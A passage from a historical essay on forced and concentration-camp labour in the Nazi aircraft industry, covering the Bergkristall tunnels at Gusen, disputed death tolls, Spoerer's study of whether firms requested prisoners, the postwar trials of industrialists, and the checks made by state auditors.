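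The meeting made Messerschmitt the client and put DEST and Fiebinger's office in charge of construction. The first phase would provide 20,000 square metres, with a possible extension to 40,000. At a second session that afternoon, the participants divided the first phase into three stages, and Messerschmitt promised that DEST would receive an advance of one million marks within a month. They also planned to send a delegation, including Lucht, Fiebinger and Franz Ziereis, the commandant of Mauthausen, to seek the support of the regional Nazi party leader.

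Fiebinger, not the SS, raised the subject of prisoners, under the third item on the morning's agenda, which also covered building materials and fuel. He said that "KZ [concentration camp] prisoners of DEST" would do the building work and that they were already on site and had quarters. This was true of some prisoners, but the project would need thousands more, whom the SS had yet to deport to Gusen. Fiebinger worried instead about the supply of managers and specialists. He had drawn up a nearly complete list, by name, of those he wanted the Air Ministry to recall from the Luftwaffe, and he asked for full protection from the draft for all specialists on the project.

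### Who the code names were meant to fool

The morning's minutes are headed "Underground production workshops at 'Hausen'", which is Mauthausen without its first syllable. The Eschenlohe project had similarly been shortened to "Esche", German for "ash tree", so the St. Georgen tunnels now became "Esche II". Perz finds it surprising how little these names disguised. The heading alone might have puzzled a stranger, but it could not have puzzled anyone who worked on the project. The same minutes also mention concentration-camp prisoners and DEST, and the minutes of that afternoon's session place the factory in "St. Georgen-Gusen".

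The main purpose of the move was to protect production from Allied bombers. Willy Messerschmitt, the firm's founder, wrote to Lucht in March 1944 that the enemy could always find dispersed factories quickly because the firm had to employ so many foreign workers. He concluded that factories had to go into bunkers or, preferably, tunnels. The Nazi leadership had earlier seen using camp prisoners as a way to keep the rocket programme secret. So the people planning these factories saw forced workers as a possible source of leaks, but considered the risk smaller if the workers were prisoners behind a fence.

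Messerschmitt may also have been hiding the project from other firms competing for such sites. Georg Meindl, head of Steyr-Daimler-Puch, the region's dominant arms firm, heard about St. Georgen only on 27 January, though experts had been surveying the site for weeks. Perz suspects that Messerschmitt had kept quiet for as long as it could. The next day Meindl demanded the tunnels for his own firm and suggested sending Messerschmitt to Leitmeritz, in Bohemia. He dropped the claim after winning approval for an even larger tunnel project near Melk, which prisoners also dug.

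Local researchers told the Jerusalem Post that the people of St. Georgen saw the prisoners pass every day and that Messerschmitt employees lodged in the village. In December 1944 the authorities closed the school to make room for more employees.

The code names confused later record-keepers, including insiders. When BMW gave up Eschenlohe for a new tunnel near Hersbruck, the name "Esche I" moved there too. Messerschmitt got the Eschenlohe tunnels back and renamed them "Ente" (duck). From mid-1944 "Esche II" was called "Bergkristall" (rock crystal), a name that had already appeared on a transfer record for 272 prisoners dated 2 January. One sketch from Kammler's office labels St. Georgen "Esche I" and assigns it to Messerschmitt's Augsburg works, but both details are wrong. Anyone tracing the site through the archives has to match it by location and floor area as well as by name.

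A disputed drawing of the tunnels shows why such checks are necessary. It is much more likely to date from 1944 than from 1942, the date some local historians give for the first plan. The earlier date would place the design a year before the raid on Regensburg. The evidence for it is a paper copy of unknown origin with a form stamp dated 1942. Perz points out that the stamp looks traced and contains a spelling mistake, and that the plan includes details, such as the numbering of the tunnels, that the builders settled only in 1944. Fiebinger's own draft from February 1944 also has a different layout, and it would be strange for him to have drawn the final version in 1942, abandoned it and then gone back to it.

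### The Fighter Staff and another 100,000 prisoners

Messerschmitt's arrangement at one site soon became policy for the whole industry. On 14 February 1944 Göring asked Himmler for as many camp prisoners as possible to build underground aircraft factories. He wrote that prisoners had so far proved to be "very useful" workers. Six days later the Allies began "Big Week", five days of raids that hit 23 airframe plants and three engine plants and cut German aircraft production by 18%.

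In a letter of March 1944, Himmler said he planned to raise the number of prisoners working for the air force from about 36,000 to 90,000, and that moving the factories underground would take about 100,000 more. The total of about 190,000 was more than a third of the 524,000 prisoners the SS counted in its camps that August. Pohl, the WVHA's head, allotted 10,000 prisoners to "Esche II" in a separate list. American prosecutors read Himmler's letter aloud at the main Nuremberg trial in December 1945, and PHDN (1945), a French history website, reproduces the transcript. Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*, a list of documents from Milch's later trial, dates the letter to 9 March 1944.

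Himmler also wrote that the Air Ministry and Pohl were planning the production programme together, and that Pohl's staff kept work at the required speed through constant supervision. This supports the view that the SS, rather than the firms, drove the prisoners. But Himmler had a reason to exaggerate the SS's role, since he argued in the same letter that giving it more responsibility would bring better results. At Gusen, Messerschmitt's engineers planned the assembly line, so they set at least part of the pace.

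On 1 March the Air Ministry and Speer's armaments ministry formed the Fighter Staff, a crisis committee with wide powers to protect and increase aircraft production. Kammler represented the SS on it. That month the Fighter Staff gave him 20 large underground projects, including St. Georgen, because they relied on prisoners. The SS formally replaced Messerschmitt as the client, but Fiebinger's office remained in charge of construction on the site and Messerschmitt still fitted out the factory.

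Kammler posted a small SS team to each site to check the quality and progress of the work and whether the builders billed the Reich correctly. The teams had too few people and too little time, and their superiors told them to rely on the engineering offices. At St. Georgen, the inspectors therefore depended on Fiebinger, whose work they were supposed to inspect. The prisoners' condition was not among the teams' main tasks, so even a fully staffed team would have mainly checked construction and billing.

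### Digging and running Bergkristall

The SS added a second camp, Gusen II, in March 1944 to house the tunnel workers. Mauthausen Komitee Österreich's *Concentration camp Gusen II* describes barracks for about 500 people each, with hardly any sanitation, two or three kilometres from the site. The camp held up to 13,000 prisoners, mostly Jews from Poland and Hungary. As many as 6,000 worked on the tunnels at a time, around the clock. Gianfranco Maris, an Italian prisoner, told interviewers that he carried 50-kilogram sacks of cement with six or seven older Jewish men, among them a professor, a surgeon and a painter. The men could not lift the sacks, and the guards or overseers murdered them.

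Speer visited in July 1944 and, according to Kammler, was "completely satisfied". Nearly half of the factory was ready by late autumn. The Mauthausen Memorial dates mass production to that autumn, while Perz says series production of fuselages began in January 1945. By the end of the war the tunnels covered about 50,000 square metres.

At Gusen, prisoners built fuselages for the Me 262, the first jet fighter to go into series production. Trains took the finished parts to sites hidden in forests for final assembly, so the common statement that whole aircraft were built at Gusen is imprecise. The Jerusalem Post reports that Messerschmitt supplied the tools and machines and gave the prisoners basic training. According to local witnesses, the company had 400 technical staff on the site.

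Several survivors remembered these employees. Abraham Zuckerman, who assembled cockpits, said that the manager taught the prisoners the work and that the "real killers" were the kapos, prisoners whom the SS put in charge of others. Aron Tenenbaum recalled that the firm sent milk to give the workers more strength, but the kapo took it for himself and his friends. He also said that the German and Austrian civilians saw the watery soup and how thin the prisoners became. At least some of the staff recognised that hunger was slowing the work, and they could see that the milk was being stolen.

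On 7 April 1945, a month before Germany surrendered, Messerschmitt's planners ordered a new timetable for the fuselage line, dividing the work into 22 steps instead of 13 so that barely trained workers could do it. By then the industry had more workers than it could use, and the Luftwaffe lacked the fuel and trained pilots to fly many of its jets. Perz assumes that the managers no longer expected to affect the war. Continuing the work kept up appearances, and the tunnel protected the firm's machine tools.

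### How many people died

The best-supported figure for the tunnels is at least 8,600 deaths. Perz counts at least 11,600 deaths at Gusen between May 1944 and April 1945 and attributes 8,600 of them to the Bergkristall project. He warns that an exact count is impossible because prisoners from the camp also worked on other arms projects. The Mauthausen Memorial also gives 8,600, as a minimum for all deaths in Gusen II, and the Mauthausen Komitee gives almost 9,000. These figures cover slightly different but heavily overlapping groups of people.

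*The "BERGKRISTALL" Underground Plant at St. Georgen*, a fact sheet on the memorial committee's website, gives a much wider range of 8,000 to 20,000 victims. The upper figure is well above Perz's count for all the Gusen camps over those twelve months. That count surely omits some deaths from the chaos of early 1945, but it would have to omit thousands for 20,000 to be right.

Popular accounts often give a far higher death toll for the aircraft itself. The Jerusalem Post reports an estimate that 35,000 to 50,000 people died building the Me 262, and *Messerschmitt Me 262*, a page on the enthusiasts' site Warbirds Resource Group, repeats it. Neither explains how the estimate was made.

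| Deaths | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000–50,000 | Forced labour on the Me 262 | The Jerusalem Post, Warbirds Resource Group |
| About 36,000 | All the Gusen camps, 1940–45 | Mauthausen Memorial |
| At least 11,600 | All the Gusen camps, May 1944 to April 1945 | Perz |
| At least 8,600 | The Bergkristall project | Perz |

The range looks very much like an estimate for the whole Gusen complex that somebody attached to the aircraft. The newspaper's article gives an official toll of 36,000 for Gusen, but also says only 20,000 of more than 70,000 prisoners survived, which would imply about 50,000 deaths. These two figures almost exactly match the ends of the range. The article seems to mix up the camps elsewhere too. It puts 25,000 prisoners in Gusen II at its height, whereas the Mauthausen Komitee gives that number for all three Gusen camps at liberation. Most of the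 36,000 died before the tunnelling was under way, many of them in the quarries, and had no connection with the jet.

However, the figure of 8,600 also leaves out deaths elsewhere in the Me 262 programme. Prisoners worked on huge bunkers for the jet at Mühldorf and Kaufering in Bavaria, which were still unfinished when the war ended, and on parts for it at other sites. The tunnels at Kahla, in Thuringia, completed only 20 to 30 of the jets, according to Walpersberg's *Production*, and forced workers died there too.

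It is hard to total the deaths across such sites for a single aircraft. Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 of the 20,000 to 25,000 deaths in the Nordhausen camps to the V-2 rocket and most of the rest to the fighter programme. But that programme included several aircraft and a series of tunnels that never produced anything, so there is no obvious way to assign its deaths to one type. The total for the Me 262 is probably well above 8,600, but nobody has shown that it reached 35,000, and the toll at Gusen certainly did not.

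### Who said they were responsible

In August 1945 Fiebinger wrote that private industry had commissioned the tunnels and that the SS had "suddenly" taken over in April 1944. He said he did not know who had negotiated for the SS. The minutes of 24 January contradict him, since they show that he attended a meeting with four representatives of an SS company and proposed using prisoners himself. The United States later recruited him under Operation Paperclip, its programme for bringing over German engineers and scientists.

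Messerschmitt's corporate successor, EADS (now Airbus), instead placed the responsibility on the SS. When the Jerusalem Post asked about Gusen, EADS heritage officer Hans-Ulrich Willbold replied that the factories had belonged to DEST and that the SS had managed everything there. He also said that most of the firm's records had been destroyed or taken by the Americans, and that he had first heard of Bergkristall only a few years earlier, when survivors demanded compensation.

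DEST owned the workshops at Gusen, but Messerschmitt chose the St. Georgen site, brought the plan to the Air Ministry and acted as client until the SS took over. The evidence was in the firm's papers, which Perz consulted in 2018 and 2019 at the Imperial War Museum's archive in Duxford.

Perz considers all the existing company histories of Messerschmitt unsatisfactory. In 2019 the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich began an Airbus-commissioned research project on the firm, but it does not appear to have published the results yet.

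## Henschel's aircraft works: whether firms could refuse prisoners

In June 1944 state officials proposed that Henschel's aircraft company use camp prisoners at Staßfurt, a salt-mining town south of Magdeburg. The company rejected the proposal after a visit to a concentration camp. In June and July it requested prisoners for its works at Schönefeld, just outside Berlin, and the authorities agreed.

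Spoerer's account of both decisions comes from a 1993 article by the historians Lutz Budraß and Manfred Grieger. He notes the camp visit but doesn't report what the visitors saw or what reasons the company gave. The visitors may have been appalled, or they may have decided that the prisoners were too weak to be useful, as Heinkel's managers had in March 1942. Even a written reason might not show the real motive, because, as Spoerer points out, firms late in the war had good cause to put only business arguments in their letters and leave out moral or political concerns.

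The Schönefeld request makes a moral objection less likely, at least as company policy. Different managers may have handled the two sites. The dates also overlap, so the firm may have started asking for prisoners at Schönefeld before anyone had visited the camp. But the wider Henschel group had already used prisoner labour. In the spring of 1943 an industry committee, in which Henschel probably had considerable influence, had arranged prisoners for the group's Rax works at Wiener Neustadt.

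Spoerer mentions no penalty for the Staßfurt refusal. Citing Budraß and Grieger's article, he writes that firms that rejected such proposals generally risked losing orders, skilled staff or even plants. The authorities still granted Henschel's Schönefeld request within weeks. Henschel was also in a better position than most firms to refuse. According to *Henschel Flugzeugwerke*, a history published by the Berlin art association nGbK, its parent firm had supplied more than half of the tanks the German armed forces owned when the war began.

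Prisoners were sent to Staßfurt despite Henschel's refusal. Archivportal-D, a catalogue of German archives, lists reports from the Buchenwald camp for October 1944 to March 1945 that include a detachment called "Reh Staßfurt". It is unclear whether these prisoners worked at the site Henschel had rejected. Prisoners worked for Henschel's aircraft company elsewhere, and Spoerer mentions that the women among them learned their jobs impressively fast.

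### Who proposed, who agreed and who prevailed

German companies long claimed that the state had simply assigned them prisoners, and the arms manufacturer Diehl still argued this in 1998. Spoerer tested the claim by sorting documented decisions with a decision tree, a diagram that branches at each choice.

Cases divide first by whether the firm or the state proposed using prisoners, then by whether the other side agreed and, if it did not, by whether the proposer got its way anyway. At Staßfurt the state proposed using prisoners, the firm refused and the state gave up. At Schönefeld the firm proposed it and the state agreed.

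"The state" here means whichever authority had the final say, which changed during the war. *Building to Death* describes how, from September 1942, companies, the armaments ministry and the armed forces applied for prisoners to the SS, which usually objected only on security grounds. The ministry gained more control in the summer of 1944 and had the final say from October. Henschel's two decisions came during this change.

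Spoerer used only cases in which the negotiations were reasonably clear. He did not treat an order to use prisoners as proof of coercion, because officials often issued one as a formality after the firm had agreed. He also did not treat a firm's application to the WVHA as proof of consent, because the authorities might have forced an arms contract on the firm and told it to apply there for workers. But if a firm had sought the contract knowing that only prisoners were available to fulfil it, Spoerer held it responsible.

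He ended up with 33 usable cases, 24 of them from private firms.

| Who proposed it | What happened | All cases | Private firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | The state agreed | 22 | 16 |
| Firm | The state refused, but the firm prevailed | 0 | 0 |
| Firm | The state refused and prevailed | 2 | 0 |
| State | The firm agreed | 3 | 2 |
| State | The firm refused and prevailed | 5 | 5 |
| State | The firm refused, but the state overruled it | 1 | 1 |

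In two-thirds of the cases, the firm asked for prisoners and the state agreed. The proportion is the same for private firms alone. Both requests that the state denied came from companies it owned or controlled. In 1941 the authorities refused, for racial reasons, to let the Hermann Göring steelworks at Salzgitter use Jewish prisoners. In January 1944 they gave the fuel company Brabag too low a priority to receive the prisoners it had requested.

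Spoerer's totals differ slightly. His abstract gives 18 cases in which private firms took the initiative, while his summary table gives 16. The detailed list in his appendix has 35 cases, including 24 successful requests, 17 of them from private firms. Two entries on that list do not fit his categories well. One concerns Jewish forced labourers who were not camp prisoners, and in the other both the firm and the state took the initiative. Leaving them out gives the totals in the summary table, which may be how he arrived at them. That doesn't explain the figure of 18 in the abstract, but none of these differences affects his conclusion.

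Each case is also a single decision, so a company can appear more than once. Krupp, the steel and arms firm, accounts for four cases. The metalware manufacturer WMF accounts for two because it applied twice. Its first request, in October 1943, was approved but failed when the firm could not find guards. It asked again in July 1944 and received prisoners.

Finding guards was a common obstacle to using prisoners, and firms had to help overcome it. According to Archivportal-D's *Einsatz 500 weiblicher Häftlinge*, the WVHA agreed on 18 July 1944 to let the radio manufacturer Opta have 500 women prisoners if it supplied 33 German women to guard them. The guards would take a short training course at the Ravensbrück concentration camp. A firm that accepted such terms had to find employees or recruits and send them for this training, so it is difficult to describe it as passively receiving an allocation.

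### What the refusals achieved

When the state proposed using prisoners and the firm objected, the firm won five times out of six. This probably overstates how safe it was to refuse, because firms that expected to lose may have agreed at once. Spoerer warns that this may explain some of the cases in which firms accepted a state proposal.

Four firms made the five successful refusals: Henschel, the Bielefeld firm Benteler, the Hamburg shipyard Blohm & Voss, and the battery maker Akkumulatorenfabrik (AFA) in Hanover. Blohm & Voss refused twice, and Benteler, like Henschel, refused after a camp visit.

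Blohm & Voss already had prisoners when it turned down more in the autumn of 1944 and again in early 1945. Its prisoners' conditions were worse than average, so the refusals do not suggest concern for their welfare. AFA refused prisoners in early 1941, but the authorities imposed them on it in early 1943. It therefore counts as one of the five successes and is also the only firm in the sample that the state overruled. Benteler is the only one of the four firms that Spoerer's account does not also describe as using camp prisoners.

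So a firm could reject a particular group of prisoners at a particular time. There is less evidence that a large arms manufacturer could avoid using camp prisoners altogether. The best example is probably Opel, which Hachtmann says decided against them for efficiency, but Opel is not among Spoerer's 33 cases.

### Why there is so little proof of coercion

Spoerer's conclusion depends on which decisions left records and which of those records historians used. Managers could see that Germany might lose the war and that they might be held to account. They therefore had every reason to record that the state had forced their firm to take prisoners and to keep the papers, but reason to destroy the evidence if the firm had asked for them. Proof of coercion should therefore have survived unusually well.

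Historians may have introduced the opposite bias. Many who studied forced labour were critical of big business and more likely to publish cases of willing firms. Some, East German researchers in particular, also misread the evidence, often treating the presence of prisoners at a factory as proof that its managers had consented.

Spoerer estimates that, after accounting for both biases, a forced case was about as likely to reach the published literature as a voluntary one. He found one forced case and 22 voluntary requests, so he concludes that coercion was the exception. If the two were in fact equally common, voluntary requests must have been 22 times as likely to reach the literature, which would be a very strong bias. But the ratio depends on a single forced case, and two more would cut it to about seven.

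Some other firms may have had prisoners forced on them. Spoerer himself notes that Franciszek Piper, a historian of Auschwitz, mentions some. Drägerwerk, a Lübeck company that made gas masks, may be another. According to Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme's *Handlungsspielräume der Unternehmen* (2019), an exhibition panel on companies' room for manoeuvre, officials requested prisoner labour to make a cheap "people's gas mask" that the firm's head, Heinrich Dräger, had not wanted to produce because it was unprofitable. He refused the prisoners by telephone. On 29 February 1944 Gerhard Maurer, who ran the WVHA office for prisoner labour, wrote to him demanding that he confirm the refusal in writing, and Dräger gave way.

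Maurer's letter survives in the company's own archive, where Spoerer would expect to find evidence of coercion. But Dräger refused by telephone, and if Maurer had replied the same way, there might be no record of the pressure. Some coercion may therefore be missing from company files because it was never written down.

Dräger's firm did not stay reluctant. According to Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme, Rudolf Blohm of the Hamburg shipyard visited its Wandsbek plant in August 1944 to ask about its experience with prisoners. The managers praised the prisoners' work and told him that "the conditions sound harsher than they actually are", although the camp fence carried a lethal 380 volts. Blohm's yard still turned down the next prisoners it was allocated. In February 1945 a senior Dräger manager led an experiment, ordered by the regime's health commissioner, to test how long people could survive in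 a sealed air-raid shelter without ventilation. The police order for it provided for 3,000 prisoners. Helene Igerc, one of the women held at Wandsbek, remembered the air getting worse and the prisoners screaming that they were dying while the door stayed locked. Even if the SS forced the firm to take prisoners, that doesn't excuse what its managers later did to them.

Spoerer's sample also leaves out construction companies, because he found no studies of how they decided to use prisoners, though more prisoners probably worked in construction than in factories. The historian Ulrich Herbert's rough estimate for late 1944, which Hachtmann quotes, is 240,000 prisoners moving industry underground and 230,000 working in private industry. Spoerer's cases are therefore weak evidence about half of the system or more. At the planning meeting for the Gusen tunnels, the engineer Karl Fiebinger raised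 the use of prisoners, which suggests that builders could be just as willing, but this is only one project.

Even within manufacturing, 33 decisions are few for a system that had at least 662 subcamps by January 1945, and they are not a random sample. Companies with good archives and a past public controversy got more attention. In *Forced Labor in the Third Reich*, Spoerer names Daimler-Benz and Volkswagen as the chief pioneers of research into firms' use of forced labour. Other companies kept historians out. Hachtmann reports that Siemens denied one researcher the files he needed for a dissertation on its camps.

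Daimler-Benz is a useful test of the argument because it looked for proof of coercion. In the 1980s the company commissioned a study meant to show that the Nazis had made it use forced labour. Critics published a counter-study, and under public pressure Daimler-Benz then paid for a critical history and opened its archives. Both Daimler-Benz cases on Spoerer's list are requests by the firm. This is good evidence that the files held no decisive proof of coercion, although Spoerer co-wrote the critical history and so was not an independent judge of it.

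*Building to Death* credits Spoerer with proving that most industrial firms asked for prisoners voluntarily. His evidence does not support so strong a claim, and he calls his results preliminary. He has shown that most of the well-documented decisions began with a request from the firm, and that some firms refused prisoners without penalty. This refutes the claim that companies never had a choice, but it does not establish what share of all firms volunteered.

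### Not knowing and having no choice

After the war, industrialists facing trial excused their use of forced labour mainly by saying that they had not known about it and that they had had no choice. These excuses are hard to reconcile, since a manager who says the state forced him to take prisoners can hardly also say he was unaware of them.

One defendant in the American trial of the steel magnate Friedrich Flick and his colleagues came close to using both defences. When the prosecution asked about prisoners who had arrived at two of the group's plants in October 1944, he answered that he had certainly not initiated it and added, "I don't know whether I learned of that matter." The prosecutor then referred the court to a letter of 17 October 1944 from one of the plants, bearing the defendant's initial, according to the transcript published by Mazal Library. The initial is good evidence that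 the letter reached his desk, but not that he could have stopped what it described.

The state overruled AFA in 1943, but the firm's managers knew what they were taking part in. They calculated that they would lose 8% or even 16% of the prisoners every month, which they called "fluctuation". At 8%, the plant would have to replace almost its entire prisoner workforce within a year, and at 16% within about six months. Most other firms could at least have guessed what they were taking part in. Spoerer argues that by the middle of 1942 managers could see the misery of Soviet prisoners of war and deported workers in German factories, and had no reason to think that camp prisoners would be in better health. At Henschel, at least some people in the company had seen a camp for themselves, during the visit before the Staßfurt refusal.

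In law, the claim of having had no choice is called the defence of necessity. The defendant admits the act but says a serious and immediate threat left no reasonable alternative. At Nuremberg, industrialists argued that the regime had set their production targets, allocated their workers and punished those who disobeyed. Some added that prisoners were better off in their factories than in the gas chambers, though Spoerer notes that none claimed to have requested prisoners to save them from the gas chambers.

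SS officials gave the opposite account. Oswald Pohl, the head of the WVHA, testified that firms received prisoners only if they had asked for them, and historians have often relied on his testimony. But Pohl was on trial too and had an interest in blaming industry. One of his subordinates, Karl Sommer, claimed that private firms had begun using prisoners only in August or September 1942 and that the SS never sent a site fewer than about 500. Both claims were wrong. AFA's experience also contradicts Pohl's account, so the courts needed better evidence than the testimony of either side.

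American tribunals tried the managers of three industrial groups in 1947 and 1948, and all three tribunals considered the defence of necessity. In the Flick case, the judges accepted it for four of the six defendants, finding that the state's labour programme had left them no real freedom to refuse. They rejected it for Flick and his deputy Bernhard Weiss, who had sought a larger order for railway wagons, and Soviet prisoners of war to help build them. Spoerer later used a similar rule, holding a firm responsible for the labour it needed if it had sought the work.

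The tribunal that tried the managers of the chemical company IG Farben also held that a defendant could not plead necessity if he had taken the initiative or gone further than his orders required. It convicted five of the 23 defendants of using slave labour, mostly over the works Farben was building at Auschwitz. *Building to Death* likewise attributes the idea of using prisoners there to the company, working closely with Göring, rather than to the SS. One judge, Paul Hebert, thought the majority had been far too generous to the other defendants, because in his view Farben's board had cooperated willingly with the whole forced labour programme.

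In the Krupp case the judges rejected the defence outright and convicted 11 of the 12 defendants on the slave labour charge. They found that the firm had wanted the workers, so no threat had overcome its managers' will. The judges accepted that if Krupp had refused, the owner might have lost control of his company and his managers their jobs, but held that this could not justify the men protecting themselves at the expense of people who had no choice. On that reasoning, the losses that Spoerer says firms risked by refusing would not have excused them for using prisoners.

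## State auditors and air force inspectors: what they checked in the aircraft plants

State officials, as well as the firms' managers, could see who was building German aircraft. State auditors read the firms' books every year, and Air Ministry price officials worked out what each aircraft had cost. Air force acceptance inspectors examined the finished aircraft. Regional armament inspectorates reported on the firms' requests for labour, the SS supervised the prisoners, and senior officials came for meetings and tours. All of them served the state that supplied the prisoners. Apart from the SS, they were there mainly because the state was also buying the aircraft, so they looked for wasted money, late deliveries and faulty parts.

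### What the auditors had to check

The auditing firm was the Deutsche Revisions- und Treuhand AG (DRT), which the Reich founded in 1922 to audit companies that it partly owned or whose debts it guaranteed. These included much of the aircraft industry, since the state owned at least part of Arado, Heinkel, Junkers and Weser. After the war DRT remained the West German state's preferred auditor, and in 1998 it merged with Price Waterhouse's German business.

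DRT's basic task was to check whether a firm's accounts were complete and lawful. Pega (2010), in *Die Tätigkeit der Deutsche Revisions- und Treuhand AG von 1925 bis 1945*, reports that Air Ministry guidelines also required aircraft firms to have more than two dozen kinds of document ready for the auditors, including leases, patents, inventories and the unit costs of their main production runs. None of these documents dealt with the workforce. DRT did not judge whether spending was technically justified, because the ministry reserved that question for its own examiners. The auditors only had to report costs that were far out of line.

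The audit report on Junkers for 1940/41, for example, gave little detail about the workforce. The firm gained about 10,000 employees that year, when the German labour market could hardly have supplied so many. Pega could not tell from the report whether they included foreigners or forced workers. The auditors gave staff costs only as a total, mentioned neither barracks nor guards, and approved the accounts without reservation. DRT did press Junkers for changes, but only to its bookkeeping and internal controls.

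Even a fuller report would have had few readers outside the government. The authorities stamped the Junkers reports as state secrets, excused the firm from publishing its accounts and closed its entry in the commercial register. Ministry officials sat on the firm's supervisory board. DRT told its staff to accommodate the special wishes of the ministry and the audited companies, provided they still checked that the accounts were lawful. An auditor troubled by what he saw in a workshop would have been reporting it to people who already knew about it or had helped to arrange it.

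### What the records of seven firms show

Other audits contained much more about workers. *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) covers seven manufacturers that made up about half of the German aircraft industry. It draws on DRT reports for six of them and company files for the seventh, Henschel. A typical report covered sales, prices, costs and the make-up of the workforce, and some listed every machine the firm had bought that year. The reports generally became more detailed between 1939 and 1942, perhaps because the regime wanted to know what production really cost.

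The historians were investigating the "armament miracle", the more than threefold rise in the official index of German arms production between early 1942 and July 1944. Albert Speer became armaments minister in February 1942 and took much of the credit. His administration made the rise look larger by choosing two weak months as the starting point of the index. Budraß and colleagues conclude that Speer's reforms mattered little in the aircraft industry, because the important changes came before the war. The Air Ministry introduced fixed-price contracts in 1937 and told firms in 1938 to concentrate on a few types of aircraft.

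Long production runs then made the work much faster. At Junkers and two smaller firms, ATG and Siebel, a Ju 88 bomber took an average of 100,000 working hours to build in October 1939 and 15,317 in August 1941. By the autumn of 1943, Junkers needed about 7,000. Across the seven firms, value added per manual worker grew by 17.3% a year in 1938 and 1939, but by less than 4% a year in 1942 and 1943.

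Economists usually attribute such gains to workers getting better at a task as they repeat it. But few workers at Junkers stayed long enough for that. Departures each year equalled between 19% and 37% of the staff, and about 40% of workers were new. The historians therefore think that mostly the managers learned. They divided the work into smaller steps, used more interchangeable parts and introduced assembly lines. At Siebel, the number of workers needed for the final assembly of one bomber fell from 9 to 2.2 in two years. Because the new methods relied less on experienced workers, factories could also use prisoners.

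The study finds that output rose after 1941 mainly because firms had more workers and equipment and used their plants more fully. At Heinkel's Oranienburg works, the extra workers were prisoners.

| Manual workers at Oranienburg | June 1942 | December 1942 | March 1943 | March 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germans | 6,462 | 5,117 | 4,410 | 3,656 |
| Foreign civilians | 3,124 | 2,938 | 2,773 | 1,386 |
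| Prisoners of war | 663 | 511 | 509 | 424 |
| Camp prisoners | 0 | 2,226 | 4,107 | 6,240 |
| Total | 10,249 | 10,792 | 11,799 | 11,706 |

These numbers come from the audit reports, so DRT's auditors at Oranienburg clearly counted the forced labourers. Their figures improve on some later accounts. They give 5,676 camp prisoners for July 1943, while Hachtmann gives almost 4,000 for the middle of that year. They also show that the switch to prisoner labour, which he dates to April 1943, was far advanced by March. But they show no camp prisoners in March or June 1942, although the SS had begun sending small groups to the works by day in the autumn of 1941. Either the SS had stopped sending them, or the firm did not count people who went back to the camp at night.

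A headcount also doesn't show deaths, because the total would stay the same if 500 prisoners died and the SS sent 500 others. The audits tracked how many employees Arado and Junkers hired and lost each year, but the study gives no such figures for prisoners at Oranienburg, where they would have been most informative.

Budraß and colleagues call Heinkel's dependence on camp prisoners exceptional. At Junkers, camp prisoners and prisoners of war made up only about 2% of employees in September 1943, while foreign civilians made up more than a third. However, the seven firms they studied mostly built bombers and did not include Messerschmitt, which had workshops at the Flossenbürg and Gusen camps. Heinkel may therefore look less exceptional compared with the other half of the industry.

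### Prices and the fee for prisoners

The Air Ministry's price examiners had more power than the auditors. Under a fixed-price contract, the ministry agreed the price of a batch of aircraft in advance, based mainly on what earlier batches had cost. A firm that built them for less could keep the difference, up to a limit, and the examiners then used its books to set the next price. Pega says the firms were guaranteed a profit of 10% of sales, whereas Budraß and colleagues say 10% was the original ceiling. A ceiling fits the results better, because the average profit at five of the firms was between 7% and 8% in 1942 and 1943.

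The system worked with a delay. Junkers had only three price cuts for its main bomber model in two years, and its profit on each aircraft tended to grow between cuts. The ministry also misjudged how far costs could fall. In 1942 it apparently thought Siebel could save no more on a set of wings, but Siebel then cut its labour costs by another quarter. But when officials found too much profit, they took it back. For example, they reduced Arado's operating profit for 1940 from 13.5% of sales to 9%. In April 1943 Erhard Milch, the ministry's head of air armament, invited firms to repay excessive profits voluntarily, which suggests he did not expect his examiners to find them all.

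It is less clear how these officials treated prisoner labour. Spoerer called the question "completely unexplored" in 1999 and kept that judgement in the 2020 English version. He found it hard to imagine that price officials would ignore a saving on wages, but thought firms would have replied that prisoners produced less. He also expected that the officials checked fewer companies as they ran short of staff.

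The 2005 study fills part of this gap, because it shows how any saving would have reached the state. Suppose the ministry set a price that allowed 10,000 marks for labour on each aircraft, and the firm then brought in prisoners and spent only 8,000. The firm would keep the 2,000 marks per aircraft until the next price review, when the examiner would find 8,000 marks in the books and lower the price, without needing to know who had done the work. A firm therefore gained most from cheap labour just after it arrived. If the prisoners worked so slowly that labour costs rose, the firm would bear the loss until the review.

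This gives some support to a BMW executive, cited by Spoerer, who denied that camp labour had been cheap for the company and pointed to the constant price checks. Because of those checks, much of any saving would have gone to the state, though only after a delay.

Budraß and colleagues find that labour costs for a Ju 88 at Junkers fell by 60% between 1940/41 and 1942/43, compared with 33% for total costs. They think the lower pay of foreigners and prisoners explains some of the fall in labour costs, but Junkers had too few camp prisoners for them to explain much of it. The study does not show an official deciding whether to accept the SS fee, or a firm's spending on barracks, as a proper cost. Pothmann's *Wirtschaftsprüfung im Nationalsozialismus* (2013) is a later history of DRT, but Pothmann's doctoral research on the firm covered its work in occupied countries and auditors' professional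 ethics, not this question.

Price officials could punish a firm financially, and did so over profits. They probably saw the effects of prisoner labour in the figures, and the pricing system gave them a reason to welcome that labour whenever it was cheap.

### Whether bad work gave coercion away

Hungry, frightened or hostile workers might build worse aircraft, and an inspector might notice. The auditors did hear complaints about people working against their will, but these were Germans whom the state had ordered to leave their jobs and home towns for arms work. ATG told its auditor that such workers needed extensive training before they were useful. Arado reported dismissing 1,100 workers in 1942 for lack of aptitude. Budraß and colleagues suspect that many conscripted Germans were trying to look incompetent so that their employers would let them go, so Arado may have recorded unwillingness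 as a lack of aptitude.

A prisoner could not safely try the same thing. The SS would have sent him back to the camp, where it killed people it considered unfit for work. This gave him a strong reason to look useful, so good work is poor evidence that a worker is free.

An Air Ministry document that compared foreign workers' productivity with that of Germans supports this. It put Russian women and skilled Czechs at 90 to 100% of the German level and Russians in general at 60 to 80%. Dutch, Danish and Balkan workers ranked lowest, at 50 to 70%. The regime treated Dutch and Danish civilians much better than people it had deported from the Soviet Union, so an official who took low output as a sign of coercion would have started with the wrong workers.

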